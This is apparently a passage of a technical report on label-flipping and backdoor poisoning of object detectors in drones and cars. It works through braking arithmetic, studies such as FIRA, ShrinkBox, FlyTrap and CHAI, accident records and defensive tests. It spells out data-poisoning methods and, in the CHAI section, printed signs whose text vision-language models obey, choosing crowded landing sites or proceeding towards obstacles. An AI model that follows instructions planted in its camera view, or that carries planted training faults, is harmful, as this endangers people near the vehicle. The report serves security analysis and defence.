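An aborted emergency landing is more serious than an aborted delivery, which mostly wastes time and money. If a drone has power for two more minutes and needs 40 seconds to inspect each landing site, it can check three. If it falsely detects a person at the best site, it may have to land on a slope or in a tree. Traffic signs stand beside roads and car parks, which are among the flat, open places a drone might choose for a landing in a city.

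A drone that follows people may also fly too close to a sign if it calculates distance from an assumed height of 1.7 metres. If it switches to a 0.75-metre sign and is set to stay 5 metres away, it will approach until the sign's box is as tall as that of a person at 5 metres. The sign is then 5 × 0.75 / 1.7 = 2.2 metres away. That leaves some room in calm air, but less than half the distance the developer intended.

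### Braking for a sign at 10 metres per second

Suppose a drone flies along a street at 10 metres per second (m/s) and its detector reports a sign ahead as a person. It takes 0.3 seconds for the drone to start braking, and it then slows by 4 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.3 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 \text{ m}$$

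The delay could easily be longer. PX4 gives figures of up to 0.2 seconds for the delay from an external vision system and typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for the drone to follow a new speed command. At the upper end, the total delay is 0.7 seconds and the stopping distance is 19.5 metres. A tracker that processes ten frames a second and waits for three matching detections adds another 0.2 seconds to the delay and 2 metres to the stopping distance.

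Real braking also starts gradually. PX4's *Jerk-limited Type Trajectory for Multicopters* explains that automatic flight limits both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With a jerk limit of 4 m/s³, the drone would need a second to build up full braking and another to ease off. This adds 5 metres, raising the original 15.5 metres to 20.5.

The detection range determines how the drone responds to the false person. With the simpler stopping distance of 15.5 metres, a drone that first detects the "person" at 20 metres stops 4.5 metres short of the sign. If it first detects the "person" at 10 metres, it is still moving at 6.6 m/s when it reaches the sign. A sign normally stands beside the flight path, so the drone passes it, the false person leaves the picture and the drone speeds up again. The mistake delays it by a second or two.

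A longer range therefore makes a false person more disruptive, although it makes real people safer. Suppose the rule is to stay 10 metres away from people. At a range of 30 metres, the drone can brake gently, at 2.9 m/s², and stop 10 metres from the sign, where it hovers and waits. At 20 metres it would have to brake at 7.1 m/s², which it cannot do, so it ends up inside the safety margin. Its next move depends on whether the developer wrote a rule for that case, such as climbing or backing away.

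The detector also has to recognise the object early enough. With the 80-degree camera and 640-pixel frame described earlier, a sign 0.75 metres wide is about 18 pixels wide in the image at 15.5 metres. At that size, a poisoned detector may miss the sign or score "person" below the threshold.

An unnecessary stop is dangerous mainly to whatever is flying behind. Suppose a second drone follows 15 metres behind at the same speed and starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the first. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 3 metres and they don't collide. If the second drone carries a heavy load and manages only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to brake instead of 12.5. The gap then shrinks by 15.5 metres, and the second drone hits the first at about 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace but may be enough to damage a propeller. A gap of 20 metres would prevent the collision.

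A detour replaces the risk from behind with a risk from the side. The drone needs 2.2 seconds to move 5 metres sideways if its acceleration in that direction is at most 4 m/s². At full forward speed it covers 22 metres in that time and 3 more during the delay, so at a detection range of 20 metres it also has to slow down. The new path may also lead towards something the original one avoided. If a lamp post comes into view 12 metres ahead when the drone is back at 10 m/s, the drone hits it at 5.3 m/s.

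In that case, the drone crashed because it detoured around a false person, a post stood in its new path, and it saw the post too late. A planner that checks the detour before leaving the original path, or slows the drone until it can see far enough, would prevent the crash.

### When other software absorbs the error

Security researchers disagree more about how much fooling a detector matters to the vehicle than about whether attackers can do it. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) review 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars and argue that an error in one component need not make the whole vehicle fail. A detector may miss an object that is still too far away to affect braking, or a tracker may keep following the object until the detector finds it again. They cite an estimate that an attack can fool a camera's detector up to 98% of the time without changing the tracker's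 output.

To test the argument, they reproduced three attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a detector, and ran them in a driving simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, each in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner and a controller as well as a detector. One attack hid the sign in more than 90% of the frames taken within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 miles per hour. The other two attacks did not make the car cross the line at any speed.

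The tracker explains most of this. The detector had recognised the sign from farther away, where the pattern worked less well, and the tracker kept the sign on its list after the detections stopped. At 10 miles per hour, the car spent so long near the sign that the tracker deleted the sign from its list.

The same mechanism gives little protection against a false person. In the stop-sign tests, the tracker preserved an earlier correct detection. A detector trained on flipped labels may never make a correct detection, because it can misread the sign from the first frame in which it detects something there. The tracker then confirms the false person and keeps it on the list even if the detector gets a few later frames right.

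A tracker can protect a drone better against missed objects than against false ones. Suppose a simplified tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row and deletes it after 20 misses in a row, and that errors in different frames are independent. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout any given run of 20. A detector that reports a false person in 60% of frames has a 93% chance of doing so three times in a row within 20 frames, which is one second of flight at 20 frames a second. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, which helps the attacker in both cases, but adding an object remains easier than removing one.

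False objects can also immobilise a vehicle. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that make a car detect a blocking obstacle or a permanently red light, so that it stays on the road and holds up traffic. The hovering drone in the running example has the same problem, but its battery limits how long it can wait.

Other work on cars supports the general argument but does not show how often it applies. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measured the effect of three object-hiding attacks on a complete driving system with four detectors. It found limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle, and proposed SysAdv, a new attack designed to account for the rest of the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that attacks can make more than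 70% of detections fail without affecting the vehicle.

An attack designed for the whole vehicle can be more effective. *AdROD* (2026) describes a simulated car approaching a stop sign that carries a SysAdv pattern. The car runs its software 20 times a second. Each trial ends in a safe stop, a stop on or slightly past the line, or no stop. With an undefended detector, the results worsen quickly as the speed rises.

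In the tests by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, the only successful attack worked at the lowest speed. The two results are compatible, because a pattern has more time at low speed to make the tracker drop the sign, while a car that recognises the sign late has less room to stop at high speed. A test at one speed therefore does not reliably predict the result at another, for drones as well as cars.

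One error may also lead to another. The vehicle's movement changes what its camera records, and *AD²* (2026) warns that this feedback can produce cascading errors in end-to-end driving systems, which use a learned model to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Similarly, a drone that swerves around a false person might bring another sign into view, misread it, and swerve again. Only a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output steers the vehicle, can reveal such a chain of errors.

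Vehicle-level tests are uncommon in work on cars. Shen and colleagues found them for only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences they surveyed, and the share was 7.4% for detectors that use cameras. They report that published attacks on drones almost always include a test of the whole system, but the review they cite mostly covers other routes of attack, such as the radio link to the ground station.

Studies of attacks on a drone's vision often measure the model's errors but not their effect on flight. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists wrong landing zones, collisions and failed missions as consequences of false camera data. In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025), a backdoored model for choosing landing zones was right on 96.4% of clean test data and 73.3% of data with the trigger. The test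 did not include a descent, so the drop in accuracy does not show how many landings would have gone wrong.

### FIRA: 48 simulated crashes

One drone study does examine how a poisoned model's errors affect flight. In *FIRA*, a paper for the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues simulated crashes of drones that keep learning in the air. They wanted to help investigators find out whether the model caused a crash, even if nobody can recover the wreck.

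The simulation used the flight programs PX4 and ArduPilot with a simulated quadcopter in Gazebo, which models the drone's physics, sensors and surroundings. The flight software ran on an ordinary computer instead of a drone. For each of four missions, the researchers first flew the drone manually and trained a model on 600 to 1,000 camera frames. The drone then flew by itself, labelled new frames automatically and updated the model after every 32 frames.

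The attackers in these tests place a trigger where the drone's automatic labelling will mislabel the frame, without editing any labels themselves. In the obstacle mission, for example, a distance sensor supplies the labels. The attackers put triggers on obstacles below the flight path, so the camera records the trigger while the sensor reports a clear path. The model learns to associate the trigger with "no obstacle", and later predicts a clear path when an obstacle with the trigger stands in the drone's way.

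In the other missions, the model labels new frames with its own classifications. For landing, the attackers put triggers near a correct landing pad, and the model learns to treat the triggers as part of the pad. It can then detect a pad where there is none.

Huang and colleagues give the success rate of the attack on the complete poisoned model for one version of PX4. The accuracy figures are for clean images:

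| Mission | Error caused by the attack | Accuracy before poisoning | Accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | landing pad reported where there is none | 98.8% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance | obstacle read as a clear path | 98.4% | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Local navigation | drone's location misidentified | 99.1% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Target following | target not recognised | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |

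These rates describe the model's answers to images. They are not shares of flights that crashed.

Before the flight, FIRA, the investigation method, analyses the flight software and maps how its modules pass data to one another and to the model. During the flight, the drone transmits selected messages and the most informative parts of the updated model, because its radio link is too slow to send everything. After a crash, FIRA looks for abnormal motor power and traces the messages backwards in time. If the messages lead back to the model, investigators rebuild it from the transmitted parts and run a program that searches for backdoors.

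In one target-following case, the error could be traced from the camera through the target-following model to the position controller and the motors, linking a false classification to the drone's movement. For this mission, however, Huang and colleagues describe the drone losing its target and hovering, which makes it easy to capture or attack. Some of the crashes reported in the study may therefore be closer to failed missions than to collisions.

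The study's best-known figure is the 95.8% accuracy (46 of 48 cases) with which FIRA attributed crashes to the model. The study does not provide a crash rate, because its evaluation started from missions that had crashed and did not count flights in which a poisoned model did no harm.

The figure also doesn't show how often FIRA would wrongly blame a model. All 48 drones had a poisoned model, so a program that always blamed the model would have been right every time. Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, says FIRA can tell cyberattacks apart from environmental and mechanical problems. Testing that would require crashes with those other causes, and the 48 cases include none.

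The cases also cover only 16 distinct combinations of mission and flight software, all with the same simulated aircraft. There are four missions and four versions of the software, each tested at three radio speeds. The radio speed affects what reaches the investigators on the ground, but should not affect why the drone crashed.

FIRA failed twice, both times because it was working from an incomplete copy of the model. In a landing case at the lowest radio speed, it identified two poisoned classes but missed the one that caused the crash. In a target-following case, it found the backdoor with about 70 groups of neurons and with about 150, but not with about 100, because the additional harmless neurons masked the suspicious ones.

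The study shows that a component's error can lead to a system failure, at least in simulation, when the flight software relies on the model. This is consistent with the argument that such errors do not always become system failures. In the obstacle mission, for example, the drone had a distance sensor, which labelled the training frames, but the sensor evidently did not override the model when the model mistook an obstacle for a clear path. A different design might have prevented that error from causing a failure.

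It also differs from the running example in several ways. The model, MobileNetV2, classified whole frames and drew no boxes. The attack needed triggers and a drone that learns in flight. In the obstacle mission, the attack made the drone fly too boldly, whereas a false person usually makes a drone fly too cautiously. The landing mission is the most similar because the model identified something that was not present and the drone flew to the wrong place, but none of the missions had a rule for people.

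### ShrinkBox: a wrong distance to a car

In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) studied another way poisoned training data could lead to an accident. They poisoned detectors for a camera-only collision-warning system in cars. The detector finds a vehicle ahead, and a second, small network called DECADE estimates its distance from features such as the size of its bounding box. The system then warns the driver, who has to brake.

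The attack leaves the class labels alone and shrinks the boxes. The researchers first fitted a curve that relates a car's distance d to the height h of its box:

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c$$

For each car they wanted to poison, they used the curve to estimate its distance, added 5 metres and calculated how tall the box would be at the new distance. They reduced the box to that height, kept its proportions and put a picture of a Pokéball on the car as a trigger. If k is 600 and c is 0, for instance, a box 30 pixels tall corresponds to 20 metres. At 25 metres it would be 24 pixels tall, so they would cut 6 pixels from its height.

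The researchers trained 60 detectors, including six on clean data, using KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. With 4% of the eligible cars poisoned, the attack success rate reached 96% in the medium-sized version of YOLOv9. The training set contained 14,800 eligible cars, so 4% is about 590 boxes, or 1.7% of all the boxes in the set.

The measure is fairly lenient. It counts an attack as successful if the predicted box's height is closer to the shrunken height than to the true one. It also covers only predictions that overlap the shrunken box with an IoU of at least 0.6, so cars the detector missed do not lower the score.

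The effect on distance is easier to interpret. DECADE's average distance error was 1.67 metres with clean detectors and rose to as much as 5.51 metres on cars with the trigger. The highest error came from a detector trained with 50% of the eligible cars poisoned, but every detector with a success rate of at least 95% led to an error of 5 metres or more. Without the trigger, the error stayed close to normal.

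The experiment shows that a fault planted in the detector's training data can pass into the next component even when that component is not poisoned. The detector learned the change, and DECADE did not correct it. The attackers chose the boxes to add 5 metres, so the size of the error was expected.

Shahzad and colleagues infer that warnings could come late or not at all, and at one point call traffic accidents guaranteed, but their evidence extends only to the distance estimate. They did not test a warning system or a vehicle. Whether 5 metres matters depends on how much margin the rest of the system has.

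The same detector error can cause a serious collision or none, depending on how early the system is designed to warn the driver. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary one, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². It needs about 35 metres to stop. If the system warns at an estimated distance of 35 metres and the estimate is 5 metres too long, the real distance is 30 metres and the car crashes at about 29 km/h. If the system warns at an estimated 45 metres, the real distance is 40 metres and the car stops with 5 metres to spare.

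ShrinkBox changes the bounding box instead of the label, but a label flip can cause a larger distance error. A drone that assumes a height of 1.7 metres would place the 0.75-metre sign at 45 metres when it was 20 metres away. If the drone waited to brake until its estimate fell to 15.5 metres, the sign would be 6.8 metres ahead. A drone flying past the sign would barely slow down, and the false person would do no harm. If the sign stood in its path and the drone had no distance sensor, it would hit the sign at 8.3 m/s.

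## Field tests and accident records

Researchers have fooled real drones and robot cars with printed patterns and signs, and official investigators have documented vehicles that moved wrongly after perception errors. None of these cases is known to involve flipped labels. The researchers attacked models that were already trained, through the camera, and the accidents had no known attacker. The cases are evidence only for the last step of a label-flipping attack, in which a perception error changes how a real machine moves.

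### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many consumer drones can film a person while following at a fixed distance. The user selects the person on a screen, and a tracking model finds the same target in each frame and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box centred in the picture. It flies forwards when the box shrinks and backwards when it grows, which keeps the distance fixed as long as the target's real size stays the same.

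*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, exploits this rule. The person the drone is following opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the camera. The tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrinks and the drone comes closer, as if the person had walked away.

The geometry of the camera determines where the drone stops. Let $d_0$ be the original distance, $s_h$ the person's height, $s_u$ the umbrella's width and r the share of that width that the box covers. The drone advances until the box looks as large as the person did at the start, which happens at the distance

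$$d = \frac{s_u}{s_h}\, r\, d_0$$

If the umbrella is 1.2 metres wide, the person is 1.7 metres tall and the box covers half the umbrella's width, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 4.2 metres. To come within half a metre, it would need a box covering only 6% of the width. Xie and colleagues therefore designed some patterns as a cascade of shapes, so that the tracker can lock onto a smaller area as the drone approaches. (They define r as a ratio of areas in one place, but the formula needs a ratio of lengths. A box with half the area is still 71% as wide.)

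They first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built themselves, with tracking models whose design they knew. For safety, an operator carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and walking forward until the bounding box regained its original size. All the patterns brought the drone within 9 metres every time, but this was an easy goal because some trials started inside that range. Only the cascading patterns brought it within half a metre, and they did so in every trial. These trials show where the tracker would send a drone, but an operator on foot cannot reproduce its speed, momentum or drift.

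The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 flights | 3 flights | none |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 flights |

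At 9 metres an attacker can catch the drone with a net gun, as the researchers demonstrated with the DJI Mini 4 Pro. They counted an approach to half a metre as a crash. Some of these drones flew into the umbrella at speed, but at half a metre the attacker can also knock the drone down, as one did with the HoverAir. The two smaller models had only 1.5 metres to cover, and Xie and colleagues suspect that these models also lack a check on the tracker's state that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has. The rates are rough because they come from only ten flights. Six successes are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

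There is good evidence that the pattern caused the approach. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests. On the DJI Mini 4 Pro's remote control, the researchers could see the tracking box shrink onto part of the pattern while the drone flew forwards at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. However, only one of their patterns worked on the commercial drones. It contains a shape like a standing person, and the researchers had designed it to attack a different tracker. Other umbrellas with similar colours did not work.

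A drone that mistakes a printed figure for its target makes an error similar to the one in the running example, but for a different reason. The tracker compares each frame with a picture of the target and does not need a class label. The researchers' drone did use a detector to look for the class "person", but only at the start, to refine the box that the user had drawn. Flipped labels could affect that drone only if a sign overlapped the user's selection. The flights support the claim that a wrong box leads to a wrong distance, which *ShrinkBox* had not tested on a moving vehicle.

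### Signs that give orders

Some experimental drones leave decisions to a vision-language model, which can read text in the camera image as well as recognise objects. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could steer such a model by putting up a sign. In their main drone scenario, an emergency forces the drone to choose between two rooftops, one empty and one full of people. The attacker places a sign on the crowded roof.

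A second language model proposes short phrases for the sign and is told which ones worked. A search program then tries combinations of phrases and colours and keeps those that succeed across many pictures. The program needs only the target model's answers, not its weights. The wording mattered more than the colours. When the researchers optimised the colours of a poorly chosen phrase, GPT-4o picked the crowded roof in 6% of landing pictures. Well-chosen phrases in plain colours raised this to 26%, and optimising both raised it to 73%.

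The table shows the share of still pictures for which each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The landing pictures come from a simulator and the robot pictures from a real camera.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, pictures used to design the sign | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Landing, new pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
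| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the road | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL sometimes chose the crowded roof even when there was no sign, so part of the attack's success rate against it is ordinary error. On new pictures, the sign raised the rate of this choice by about 30 percentage points for InternVL and 71 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o reading text better. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to attack this way.

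The researchers also ran the landing as a closed-loop test in AirSim, a drone simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the simulated drone always landed on the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone went to that roof in 92% of runs. The researchers replayed the same approach path each time, so the figure covers changes in angle and light along one flight, not a range of flights.

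Burbano and colleagues also used a real robot car, with a second vehicle blocking its way so that the correct command was to stop. They printed the signs, photographed the scene through the car's camera under different conditions, and counted how often the model's command was to proceed. The rates are shares of wrong commands, not collisions. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the sign, so the test does not show how the models would have reacted to a harmless one. They did not fly a real drone in any of their tests.

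GPT-4o's explanations show how this error differs from reading a sign as a person. In one robot test, the model correctly identified the vehicle ahead, the words "PROCEED ONWARD" on it and the risk that the car might collide with something. It still output an instruction to proceed, because the sign suggested this was safe. The model described the scene correctly but treated a stranger's text as an instruction. A detector trained on flipped labels misidentifies the sign itself, whatever its text, and the planner then applies a sensible rule for people to a sign.

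Correct labels would repair the poisoned detector but would not stop a vision-language model from obeying signs. Burbano and colleagues conclude that such a model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, and they note that simpler perception networks are not vulnerable to this attack. Their sign sends the drone towards people, whereas misreading a sign as a person usually makes a drone keep its distance.

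Another of their tests, on the drone tracking system CloudTrack, comes closer to misclassification. CloudTrack uses a detector to find cars and a vision-language model to decide which one matches a description. The researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car in simulated pictures, and the model identified it as the patrol car the drone was looking for. With GPT-4o, signs of this kind succeeded in 91% of new pictures. The wrong label came from text in the scene instead of from the training data.

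### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had made of her second by second. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

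| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

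The class affected the car's movement because the software used it to predict an object's path. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk, but only from speeds observed while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept starting again with an object that seemed to be standing still or moving along the next lane.

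The lost time would have been enough to prevent the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 miles per hour (20 m/s). It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres with the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, which was 7 m/s² with a gradual build-up. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the pause for fear that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Under the software's own limits, braking immediately at that point would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour, so the earlier classification errors did more harm than the pause.

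The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the software's errors. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

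The Uber crash is the best-documented case in which wrong classes led to wrong motion, but the software mistook a real person for something else, the reverse of reading a sign as a person. Its classification also kept changing. A detector trained on flipped labels may classify the same sign as a person in every frame, which would preserve the sign's tracking history. In Uber's software, that history would have shown a stationary object beside the road, and the car might well have driven on. A planner that predicts where people will go can be less sensitive to a false person than one that keeps a fixed distance from anybody.

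Uber's one-second pause suggests that label-flipping attacks could also cause harm indirectly. A developer whose vehicles keep stopping for objects misread as people has a reason to make them slower to react, which also delays their reaction to real people.

### Braking for nothing

Cars sometimes brake for obstacles that do not exist. Tesla drivers have often reported this and call it "phantom braking". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in February 2022. Its opening file, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026 with NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). By then, the investigation covered 695,000 cars and NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints. Including reports to Tesla, the total was about 25,900, not counting duplicates.

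In a typical complaint, a car using cruise control or a more advanced driving aid slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, though the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many of the incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Slowing by 15 miles per hour in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², close to the 4 m/s² assumed earlier for a drone that brakes for a misread sign.

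NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, because drivers usually pressed the accelerator, and the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. This is somewhat reassuring about false detections in general, but the outcome depended partly on the drivers, and a delivery drone has nobody on board to override it.

The file does not identify what the cars' software classified as an obstacle, though shadows are a plausible explanation. NHTSA notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits the expectation that a second sensor can correct a camera's error, but the timing is weak evidence of a cause. Tesla changed the relevant software in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.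 NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, and states that this is not a finding that no defect exists.

The agency has gone further in investigating collisions in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving system allegedly did not detect that poor visibility had degraded its view, the subject of a separate *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2026). In March 2026 it moved that investigation to a stage that typically precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). An attack that makes vehicles too cautious would mostly cause needless stops, which give a regulator less reason to act than crashes do.

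### Accidents with delivery drones

Of the several official accident records involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, the most relevant is the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), which describes a test in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. Amazon was testing how the drone lands when something interferes with its departure after a delivery. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. After coming to rest on the ground, it made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

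The detection in this case was correct, but the manoeuvre that followed led to a collision with something else. A sign misread as a person could cause a similar collision, like the detour into a lamp post calculated earlier, if the drone's rule for people made it descend or swerve without checking the new path. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. NTSB investigators did not travel to the site, and the account of the flight comes from Amazon.

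Two months earlier, on 16 December 2024, an MK30 had lost engine power in flight at the same test site. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication after a software update. The flight software acted on a false reading, as it would with a flipped label, although the explanation involves no camera or class label. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon later used several sensor inputs so that a wrong laser scanner reading could no longer cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes in March 2025.

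On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane had gone up between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m., according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Its operator felt the first impact at 9:49 and was still examining the damage when the second drone struck. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, lists one of the collisions at about 9:58. The preliminary findings do not give a cause. A map made before that morning would not have shown the crane, so the drones presumably had to detect it themselves.

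If the cause turns out to be a perception error, the crane case would illustrate a risk that label flipping also poses. Drones of the same model run the same software, so a second drone can repeat the first one's error within minutes. A detector trained on flipped labels would likewise misread the same kind of sign on every drone in the fleet.

These records describe drones that hit things or lost power, and none describes a drone stopping or swerving for a person who was not there. Accident files are unlikely to include such an event, because a drone that hovers in front of a sign and then flies home has had no accident. Even collisions do not always receive a full inquiry. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that when an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, the FAA looked into it but the NTSB did not.

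### Why a poisoned detector could go unrecognised

There are few public examples of poisoning outside the laboratory, and the NIST taxonomy lists none involving an object detector. Its list does not come from a review of accident files, and it does not rule out the possibility that someone has poisoned such a detector.

Even a thorough review might miss a real attack, because a poisoned model's errors look like ordinary ones. If a drone stops at a pedestrian crossing sign, its log may show a box labelled "person" with a confidence of 0.8. A detector could produce that entry because somebody flipped its training labels, because an honest annotator made the same error, or because the sun was low. The Tempe investigators had unusually complete data from the car and could list every class the software assigned. Such a list shows what the model got wrong and when, but not how it learned the error.

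Investigators would have to examine the training set as well as the vehicle to find a label flip, comparing the labels with the images or with an older copy. They would also need a reason to suspect the data. A method like FIRA may trace a crash back to the model, but it searches for backdoors by looking for the effect of a trigger, which a plain label flip does not have. Ordinary maintenance can also remove the evidence. A developer who notices the detector mistaking signs for people may retrain it with additional, correctly labelled examples, which fixes the problem without revealing who caused it.

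The lack of known cases proves little, because its weight as evidence depends almost entirely on how often people would recognise poisoning, and nobody has measured that for detectors in use. Suppose attackers had poisoned the detectors of ten fleets, and the chance of anyone recognising the cause was one in twenty for each fleet, independently of the others. The chance that all ten cases would remain unknown is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the chance of recognition were one in two, that figure would be about 0.1%.

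The lack of known cases is some evidence against large, crude attacks. Rising complaints about phantom braking led NHTSA to open its investigation within about three months, and the operator of a fleet that stopped at every traffic sign would probably notice sooner. The operator would then know that the detector was wrong, but could still blame the error on bad training data and never learn that someone had planted it.

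## Tests of defences applied to the data and the trained model

A developer can look for flipped labels in the annotation file before training, or for their effects in the trained detector. The easiest test of the detector needs only a few hundred images whose labels the developer has good reason to trust.

### A confusion table on trusted labels

A confusion table can reveal a flip that mAP hides. The tester matches each detection to the real object it overlaps, whatever class the detector gave it, and counts which classes the objects of each true class received. A test with 200 signs and 1,000 people might produce these invented figures:

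| Objects and detector | Reported as sign | Reported as person | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 signs, clean detector | 180 | 2 | 18 |
| 200 signs, poisoned detector | 8 | 174 | 18 |
| 1,000 people, clean detector | 1 | 900 | 99 |
| 1,000 people, poisoned detector | 0 | 901 | 99 |

A developer can recognise the attack from the second row even without a clean detector for comparison, because ordinary weaknesses rarely make a detector mistake 87% of signs for people.

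The table should count every detection that the drone would act on. At a flip rate of 0.3, an ideal detector still scores a clear sign highest as "traffic sign", so a table that lists only the top class looks normal. If the planner reacts to every "person" detection above 0.25, the tester has to count all of those too, and one sign may then appear in two columns.

When flips are concentrated on one kind of sign, the results table needs a separate row for each kind. If 20 of the 200 test signs are stop signs and the detector reads all of them as people, the row for all signs shows a 10% error rate, which a developer might accept, while a row for stop signs shows 100%. The test set has to include the affected kind of sign, but it needs few examples. If the detector misreads half of the signs of that kind, testing five of them gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one error.

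If the attacker has also flipped the test labels, a misread sign counts as a correctly detected person in the results. Published test sets can also contain wrong labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives examples of objects with the wrong class in all four detection datasets it examines. A developer can have a second team annotate the test images again without access to the original labels.

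A detector with a triggered label flip can pass a test if none of the test images contains the trigger, although heavy poisoning may still be detectable. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) repeated the *BadDet* attack that relabels every object in a marked image, using a small set of 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. With 30% of the training images poisoned, YOLOv10 reported the target class in 17% to 39% of cases when the trigger was present, depending on the trigger's size. It often misread images without the trigger at a similar or higher rate. Its F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.9 to between 80 and 86. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused more of the damage than the trigger, and they note that a correctly labelled test set could reveal the false labels.

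### Finding labels with a high loss

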